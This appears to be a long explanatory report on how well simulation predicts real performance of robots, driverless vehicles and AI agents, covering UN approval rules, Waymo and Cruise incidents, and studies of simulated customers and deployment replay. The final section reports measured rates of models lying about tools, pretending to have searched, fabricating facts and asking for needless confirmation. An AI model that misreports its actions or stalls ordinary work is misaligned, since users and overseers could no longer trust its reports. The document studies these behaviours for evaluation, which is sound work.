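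The developers also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a disaster site. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the developers suggest that their method could reliably evaluate robots before deployment in such places. The evidence does not support this, because RoboArena's real trials took place elsewhere. It shows that changing the scenery barely changed the simulated ranking. If smoke or bulky equipment changed the real ranking in those places, the simulated ranking would be wrong there, but its correlation with the RoboArena leaderboard would be the same.

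### How far can a developer rely on these correlations?

Together, the studies make a good case for using simulation to choose which policies to test on a real robot. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one policy for packing the toy performed best on the real robot after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, and its simulated scores peaked at the same point. A developer could have used the simulator to avoid running real trials on the later version.

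The evidence for finer choices is weaker. Three of Ranawaka and colleagues' tasks had only three policies each, so a random order would be right one time in six. The correct order across several tasks is more convincing, although the same policies appear in each. The real scores are also uncertain. On the drawer task, two policies scored 60% and 48% in 25 real trials each, and this 12-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points. The simulated scores gave the same order, but more real trials could reverse the order of the real scores.

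More simulated runs or more judges cannot show whether simulated scores predict real ones. Jangir and colleagues collected over 8,500 human preferences between pairs of robot videos, covering six policies and about 100 scenes. Those votes make the simulated ranking more precise, but people were judging simulated runs, so the number of votes doesn't show whether the policies would rank the same way on real robots.

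Correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a simulator's errors vary between policies with a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the real scores. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the expected correlation is about

30 / √(30² + 10²) ≈ 0.95

If every policy is nearly ready for use, the real scores might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The same simulator would then have a correlation of about

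3 / √(3² + 10²) ≈ 0.29

Studies that include weak policies or early checkpoints can therefore report a high correlation that would disappear among the candidates a developer might actually clear. The warehouse operator could use a simulator to reject a poor controller, but would need real trials to choose between two good ones. To estimate a success rate, the operator would need paired trials of its own robot and task, as in SureSim.

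### Damage and rare failures

The scores in these studies measure task success, progress or human preference, not injury or damage. In Ranawaka and colleagues' drawer task, the robot succeeds if it opens the drawer, picks up the marker, puts it inside and closes the drawer. It would still succeed if it knocked a glass off the table on the way. The people comparing videos for Jangir and colleagues could object to a rough movement, but they would be judging how it looked in simulation.

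A simulator's accuracy about task success is weak evidence that it predicts collision forces accurately. It could correctly predict that a robot will put a bin on a shelf but underestimate how hard the robot's arm would hit someone standing there. A video model that predicts only images does not calculate forces, so a tester would have to guess them from the pictures. Choromanski and colleagues' scenes with scissors and a human hand came closer to testing for harm, but they did not measure how often harm would occur.

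There are also too few real trials to catch rare failures reliably. A policy that fails dangerously once in 100 runs has a 78% chance of completing 25 trials without a dangerous failure. If the simulated runs show no dangerous failures either, that agreement is no evidence that the simulator can produce them, as with the falls on oil.

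## Can driverless vehicles be approved on simulated driving?

Under the UN's new rules for driverless vehicles, simulation can supply only part of the evidence for approval. A manufacturer must also test on a track and on public roads, and must show that its simulator is credible. US manufacturers need no such federal approval, because they certify their own vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published favourable results from simulation and public roads. But several recalls since 2023 followed mistakes that few human drivers would make, and a simulator that reconstructs human drivers' crashes is unlikely to reveal such mistakes.

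### What the UN rules require

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the new rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) is written so that countries without type approval, such as the United States, can use it too.

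Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. The GTR has no force in a country until that country adopts it into its own law.

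GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the GTR's main requirements. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle can safely do all of the driving. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety.

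A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that engineers can check. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles. It could support this with road recordings that show how early the sensors detect people, track tests that show how quickly the car stops, and simulations that combine the two for thousands of speeds and distances. If the simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, the whole claim is in doubt, even if the braking figures are correct.

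The vehicle must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation sets no single performance figure to prove this. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group contributed to the rules, calls the safety case and the continued learning from vehicles in service a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. A traditional rule might specify a maximum stopping distance, which any laboratory can measure, but an assessor reviewing a safety case has to judge whether its argument is convincing.

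### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

The rules apply to the whole simulation toolchain, which includes the simulator, its models and data, and the software that connects them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, amendments proposed two weeks before the vote require the manufacturer to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. The rules also cover how the manufacturer validates the toolchain and, more controversially, the qualifications of the people who work on it.

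Similar requirements already existed. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and brake while a human driver supervises, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), have an annex much like it. Both use the engineering vocabulary of verification and validation.

A manufacturer that wants to simulate emergency braking would first record which version of each model it used, where the data came from and who did the work. It would then define the scope, for example dry and wet asphalt at up to 60 km/h but not snow. Next, it would verify the software and identify the inputs that most affect the result. Finally, it would validate the simulation by checking that its stopping distances match track tests within a set tolerance, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

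The tolerance limits what the simulation can prove. If simulated and real stopping distances can differ by half a metre, a car that stops 30 cm short of a pedestrian in simulation might hit one on a real road, while a car that stops three metres short probably would not. Neither result is much evidence that the car would detect a real pedestrian, because the track tests in this example validated only the braking.

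The two sets of rules differ mainly in what happens if the simulation is wrong. UN Regulation 171 makes drivers responsible at all times and requires them to monitor the road constantly, so an attentive driver may catch a fault that the simulation missed. Vehicles approved under the EU rules may have no driver to catch it. By the FDA's reasoning about model risk, the same simulator would then need stronger evidence that it is accurate.

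The EU rules as published in 2022 also give an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The UN rules replace this target with the comparison to a careful driver. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the EU target. That would take a hundred vehicles 34 years of driving day and night. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on other evidence, and simulation will probably be a large part of it, which makes the credibility annex important.

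### What the assessor may test again

Both UN versions allow the assessor to check the manufacturer's evidence through confirmatory tests, though under the draft GTR each country could decide whether to use them. A European Commission proposal for the guidance on Regulation 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the vehicle's design, its safety claims and its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it is meant for). The scenarios could be inside that domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, if the manufacturer claims that its car recognises heavy rain and stops safely, the assessor could test how it responds when the rain begins.

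The confirmatory tests may also be virtual if the toolchain is capable of them. This is a reasonable way to check whether the manufacturer reported its simulated results honestly. But rerunning the same toolchain cannot reveal errors in its simulated physics or sensors, so the assessor would need a physical test or a different simulator to find those.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposed procedure for failed tests. The assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the tests. If it gets the same result, it has to develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If the result differs, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. That is sensible for a track test that depends on exact timing, but the proposal as summarised doesn't specify what happens if they can't agree.

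These details may still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a list of mismatches in Regulation 185 in September 2026, including requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has raised a different problem. Some vehicles now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, and if one fails a test, engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure or find its cause.

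### Can simulation alone satisfy any requirement?

A manufacturer can't validate a driverless vehicle by simulation alone, because it has to use all three kinds of test. The rules appear to allow more reliance on simulation for individual claims in the safety case. For example, a manufacturer can't safely stage a motorway pile-up with real people, so its evidence about that situation may come almost entirely from simulation. It would still need physical tests to validate the simulation toolchain.

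The rules do not specify how many physical tests are enough, or how closely they must match the simulated situation. A manufacturer could validate its braking model thoroughly on a track and still have little evidence that its simulated drivers behave realistically in a pile-up. The assessor will have to judge whether that is acceptable, at least until the guidance covers this.

Regulators have also been cautious about using simulation to approve vehicles other than driverless ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing in UN vehicle rules generally. Participants were still discussing safety margins and levels of credibility, and said virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing.

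### Where US law stands

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. The standards cover features such as brakes and crash protection, not whether software drives well. A company can therefore rely heavily on simulation even if no federal official has assessed its simulator. States can set their own conditions, however, and California, for example, requires permits for driverless vehicles.

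The GTR does not change this by itself. Countries that signed the underlying treaty are expected to start a process for adopting a GTR, but they can give notice that they will not incorporate it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027.

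NHTSA also asked for comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, supported the safety case but warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It asked for objective criteria for comparing the vehicles with a human driver. It also wanted companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage.

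The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adopting the GTR internationally but objected to much of its detail. It called the simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", particularly those on staff qualifications, and said regulators should assess a simulator's outputs instead. It also argued that NHTSA lacks the legal power to review safety cases before release, and that no country has the technical capacity to review them in the depth set out in the draft.

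The argument about outputs is only partly convincing. An assessor can compare outputs with real measurements where they exist, but simulation is most useful where they don't. There, the assessor has to consider how the team built the model and whether the team understood its limits. A list of qualifications is still weak evidence of either, since a well-qualified team can build a poor model.

The Alliance has a stronger point about the lack of a threshold for how much validation is enough. A manufacturer can't plan its tests efficiently if an assessor may always ask for more. Consumer Reports raised nearly the same problem, since a vague standard is also hard to enforce against a manufacturer that has done too little validation.

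The June amendments addressed few of these comments. They clarified that the detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply only if such tests take place or are required, and they replaced one reference to an approval authority with more neutral wording. They also required documentation of each toolchain's scope and limits, which added to the requirements the Alliance wanted to reduce. The summary of the amendments includes no numerical threshold for validation and no change to the rules on staff.

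### Waymo's simulated fatal crashes

In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published one of the most detailed simulated tests by a driverless-vehicle company. They took 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated, and reconstructed how the vehicles and people had moved. They then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software and reran each crash. In some crashes the software could take either driver's place, so there were 91 simulations.

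The researchers distinguished between the initiator, whose action started the crash, and the responder, who had to react to it. A driver who runs a red light and hits another car, for example, is the initiator.

| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

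Software that does not drive drunk, speed or run red lights will avoid many fatal crashes simply by driving normally. The perfect result for initiators therefore reflects a real safety benefit, but it is little evidence of how the software copes with an emergency. The responder simulations are a harder test because somebody else creates the danger.

Even there, the original driver may be too easy a comparison, since that driver could have been tired or distracted. In a follow-up study, Waymo's researchers used a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, compared with 75% for Waymo's software. The test had at most 39 responder simulations, so the difference is no more than five crashes. This suggests that the software is at least comparable to a very attentive driver in these scenes, but it doesn't show how much better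 the software is.

The reconstructions also have gaps. The original cars carried none of Waymo's sensors, so there is no recording of what those sensors would have detected. Police evidence can show where a car braked and roughly how fast it was going, but it may not show how glare or a parked van affected the view. Waymo built both the driving software and the simulation, and an independent team that reconstructed the same crashes might make different assumptions about the seconds before impact.

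The choice of crashes matters more for approval. Each crash killed someone while humans were driving, so the set contains the mistakes that humans make. The test can show that the software would have prevented those deaths, but it can't show that the software will cause few new ones, because a driverless vehicle could make mistakes that humans don't.

Waymo has also used simulation to complete events that began on real roads. In a report on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona, it counted 47 collisions or other contacts, of which 18 had happened on the road. In the other 29, a safety driver had taken over, and Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover. The simulations use real sensor recordings up to the takeover. After that, the result depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

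### The record on public roads

Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent.

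These differences are large and were measured on real roads. Waymo employees wrote the study, but the company has to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check many of the events. The human benchmark is less certain because people don't report every minor crash to the police, and researchers must estimate the rest. Underreporting is less of a problem for serious injuries, but those are so rare that the interval is wide.

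Waymo's record of 56.7 million miles was still too short to show whether its vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a fleet no safer than average would often have none. The figures also come from Waymo's vehicles with the software, maps, remote staff and service areas of that period, so they are weaker evidence for a new city with snow and no evidence for another company's vehicles.

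The road results and the reconstructed crashes both favour Waymo, but neither validates the other, because they involved different software, different roads and mostly different kinds of crash. Waymo also learns from driving on roads, so its road record could be excellent even if the simulator were poor. Checking the simulator would require paired trials based on real events from Waymo's fleet.

### When a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian

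On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The vehicle was programmed to pull over after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic. One of its cameras still had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

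It is not publicly known whether Cruise had simulated this sequence. A simulator would have revealed the fault only if it included another car knocking a pedestrian into the taxi's path and realistically modeled how the sensors respond to a person under the vehicle. The run would also have had to continue after the taxi hit the pedestrian, because a test that stopped there would have recorded a crash that was hard to avoid and missed the decision to pull over.

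Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and Cruise's cars had driven only about 5 million without a driver. Cruise was therefore unlikely to find the fault in time through road testing. Engineers could have found it without road testing by asking what the car should do when a person is underneath it, then testing that with a dummy.

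### Objects that Waymo's software misjudged

Three Waymo recalls involved objects that human drivers would usually recognise as obstacles.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two vehicles hit the same pickup truck, which was facing backwards and at an angle behind a tow truck |
| June 2024 | 672 | A vehicle hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley |
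| May 2025 | 1,212 | Vehicles had at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers |

In the tow-truck case, Waymo said its driving software mispredicted where the towed pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. The software therefore had a wrong model of how towed vehicles move. A simulator in which towed vehicles always followed in line behind the truck would have hidden this error, but Waymo has not published enough to show whether its simulator worked this way.

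The software had given the utility pole too low a score for the damage it could cause. This fault should have been easy to reproduce in simulation once somebody thought to place a pole at the edge of the driving surface. It is harder to judge whether simulation would have exposed the collisions with chains and gates. A simulator that gives the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects will miss any collision caused by the sensors failing to detect a thin chain. One that also models the sensors could reveal it, but only if its chains are as hard to detect as real ones. It is not known what Waymo had simulated before either recall.

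### School buses and a failed fix

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin then reported 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over software that could let them stop for a bus and then drive on.

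A stopped school bus is an ordinary situation that any list of test scenarios for US roads should include, so the failure probably did not come from an unforeseeable danger. Perhaps the simulated buses had clearer lights than real ones, or the simulated cars always approached from a direction where the signals were easy to see. These are guesses, because the public evidence does not establish whether the scenario was missing from the simulation or simulated inaccurately.

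Whatever tests Waymo used to approve its software fix did not predict how the fix would perform in Austin. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November, but the Austin district said that at least five of the violations happened after that. More followed the recall, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

In one later violation, a remote worker responding to a query from the vehicle wrongly said that the bus did not have its signals on, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The vehicle would pass this case in a simulation where remote workers always give the right answer. To estimate how often the whole service breaks the law, Waymo would need to test its staff too, with the same images and time pressure they have at work.

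### Problems that involve the whole fleet or the driver's caution

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes send a confirmation request to remote staff, and so many vehicles sent one at once that a backlog formed. Some of the waiting vehicles blocked traffic.

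Even an accurate simulation of one car at one unlit traffic light could have missed this delay. It arose because hundreds of vehicles needed help from a limited number of staff, so the simulator would have needed to include the whole fleet and the queue for help. It is not known whether Waymo had simulated a power cut on this scale. The warehouse operator would face the same problem if all its robots stopped at once and needed the same technician.

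On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its vehicle had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a standard scenario in simulation, but it is not known whether Waymo had simulated this street or one like it.

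Waymo's comparison may be correct about braking, but NHTSA is also investigating whether the vehicle was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The comparison can't show that if the model driver also starts at 17 mph, because a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might already have slowed to 10 mph.

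## Do simulated users and tools predict how AI agents behave in service?

Simulated users and tools are good enough for rough comparisons between AI agents, but they often fail to predict how frequently an agent will succeed or misbehave in service. When researchers replaced simulated customers with people, they found that most of the simulations had made the agent look better than it was. OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying real conversations and having the model respond. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it later observed, but one was too low by a factor of 21.

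### Four places where a test can differ from the job

A simulator for a software agent needs no friction or camera colours, but it does need a customer to make requests and a booking system to respond. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that agent developers are treating this as a new problem when roboticists have studied it for years. The team, from Arizona State University, traces the sim-to-real gap to four parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that repeatedly observes, acts and receives a result. Suppose an airline wants to clear an agent that changes bookings. Each part could differ between the test and the job:

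| Part | In the test | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (what the agent receives) | A clear request in English | A request in Chinese |
| Action (what it can do) | A few tools with distinct names | Two tools with the same name, one of them with an empty description |
| Transition (how the world responds) | The booking system answers at once | The system times out or returns half a record |
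| Reward (what counts as success) | The booking ends up correct | Waiting time and the cost of each tool also count |

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed figures for observation, taken from a separate study that two of them co-wrote on how models fill in software commands. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases with English requests and 28.5% with Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a Chinese word where the software expected an English one. An airline that tested only in English would have preferred Qwen, even though it was the worse agent for Chinese-speaking customers.

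Liu and colleagues recommend a remedy from robotics, deliberately varying the test with typing errors, misleading tools and random timeouts. This can reveal weaknesses, but only to disturbances that somebody thought to include. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test whether the remedy closes the gap. The four parts are still a useful checklist, as long as the airline also tests them in combination. For example, a timeout might lead an agent to repeat a payment that had already gone through.

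### People in place of simulated customers

Two teams have used τ-bench to measure how much the simulated customer matters. τ-bench is a set of 165 customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop. In each task, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The agent talks to this customer, follows the company's policies and updates a database. It passes if the database is exactly right at the end and the customer has received any information the task called for.

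The researchers gave people the same instructions as the simulated customers and kept the agent and the database the same, so their studies test only the simulated customer. The shop was still imaginary, and the participants had no real orders.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States, and three of them attempted each of the 165 tasks. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, then compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, wrote quite differently from people:

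| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, a person typed only those and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

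Zhou and colleagues score this kind of similarity from 0 to 100. If a behaviour occurs at rate *M* with the simulator and *H* with people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other measures, which are how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

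The index is a poor guide for an airline that mainly wants to predict success rates. GPT-5.1 scored higher on it than GPT-4o, 73.5 against 71.2. But on tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-5.1 as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. The agent's success rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1 points, though much of that could be chance because each difficulty level had only a few dozen tasks. So GPT-4o predicted success nearly as well as another group of people did, even though it wrote far less like a person.

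Making a simulator more lifelike can make its predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, polite wording fell from 44% of its messages to 28%, closer to the 11% in people's messages. But its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The experiment was small and tested only one prompt, so a better prompt might still help.

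### Does simulation flatter the agent?

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people as customers. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" in which the simulated customer supplies every detail early and stays cooperative when the agent makes mistakes.

The true difference could be larger. The researchers kept only conversations in which a GPT-5 judge found that the participant had role-played well and answered the survey carefully. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some of the confused customers a real airline would have to serve.

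However, the agent succeeded less often with four of the simulated customers than with people. Developers had specially trained these four models to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to difficulty in following complicated instructions, which fits the models' low scores on the index.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and Cohere, a language model developer, reached a more mixed conclusion. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested an old agent with one customer and a new agent with the other could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

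The researchers then selected 18 shop tasks and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o had already attempted each task five times with a simulated customer. The researchers chose three tasks at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%, so GPT-4o's average success rate in simulation was 50%.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
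| Tasks | 165, airline and shop | 18, shop only |
| Success with people in the US | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

Both studies found that simulation overestimated agents' success overall, but Seshadri and colleagues found that it underestimated success on the hardest tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people in the US. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

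The result for the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks. The agent scored 0% on these tasks in simulation, so it could only do the same or better with real people. Luck also matters with so few runs. An agent that completes a task 31% of the time in simulation still has a 16% chance of failing it five times in a row. When the researchers asked the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They see this as evidence that the prompt matters, but some tasks would probably have moved if they had repeated the runs with the original prompt. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by averaging over all their simulators to decide how hard each task was.

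The simulation's accuracy also depended on who the customers were. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulation overestimated its success by more than ten points. The difference between the two groups was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the lower figure comes from only 22 people.

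The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But they had recruited only white speakers of the standard dialect and only Black speakers of the vernacular, so they could not separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

An airline therefore can't correct its simulated score by subtracting a standard amount. It would have to test some of the same tasks with people like its own customers, as in the paired trials for robots. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

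Tests with people can also change what a developer decides to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who looked only at simulated failures might improve how the agent uses tools but do little to help it cope with customers who misread a question or leave out a detail, as some will in service.

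### When the customer and the database disagree

Both studies measured success with τ-bench's automatic check. Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had completed their task. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and they thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed.

Customers can misjudge whether an agent handled their request correctly. A customer may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order, or because it gave a refund that company policy forbids. But the check can also fail an agent that solved the problem in an acceptable way the check's designers hadn't expected, and some τ-bench tasks have known faults. This is what Liu and colleagues call a reward gap, and a better simulated customer would not close it.

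Using a language model as the judge creates other errors. On a three-level scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did. It also gave higher ratings than people for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to judge that the agent had completed the task. An airline that relied on these ratings could overestimate how much customers would like the agent.

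### Replaying real conversations

An AI developer with millions of users can avoid inventing customers by reusing what real ones wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI does this. Their method, deployment simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
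2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another language model, the grader, label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, then asked for the yearly cost. The replay keeps both of the user's messages and GPT-5.2's first answer, but has GPT-5.4 answer the second message. The user's words are real, but the user can't react to the new answer, just as the other cars in a replayed drive can't react when the vehicle being tested brakes. Replaying more than one turn made no meaningful difference in the team's preliminary experiments.

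The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 family, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only chats from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The forecasts in this part of the study therefore cover ordinary ChatGPT use, not agents that work through long tasks.

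### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's existing tests include "challenging prompts", which are real messages that caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

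This is good evidence that replay can detect large changes, though the comparison somewhat understates how well the older tests did. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where they found no failures in either model and so predicted no direction of change. The team made its forecasts without seeing the results for only four of the 13 cases, all from GPT-5.4. The other nine were reconstructions of earlier releases.

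Predicting whether the rate will rise or fall is also easier than predicting the rate itself, because the team compares simulated rates for the old and new models. Errors that affect both equally cancel out, as they do when a simulator ranks two robots.

For the rates themselves, the team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
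|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had made a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled. If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily in simulation and failed in service.

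Across all 20 kinds, the forecasts did not beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same. They were closer in 11 cases but not better on the average score the team had chosen in advance. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the simple assumption. The forecast had the smaller error in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

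That defence is of limited use before release, when the developer knows which changes the simulation predicts but not which will happen. In the published figures, eight forecasts differed from the previous model's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of those were more accurate than assuming no change, and four were less accurate. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast just because it predicts a large change.

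Many of the forecasts were still close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical error would be forecasting 15 when the real rate is 10. Such a forecast can help a developer decide which problems to investigate, even if it is too uncertain to show that a rate is below a limit.

The team publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the observed rates. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

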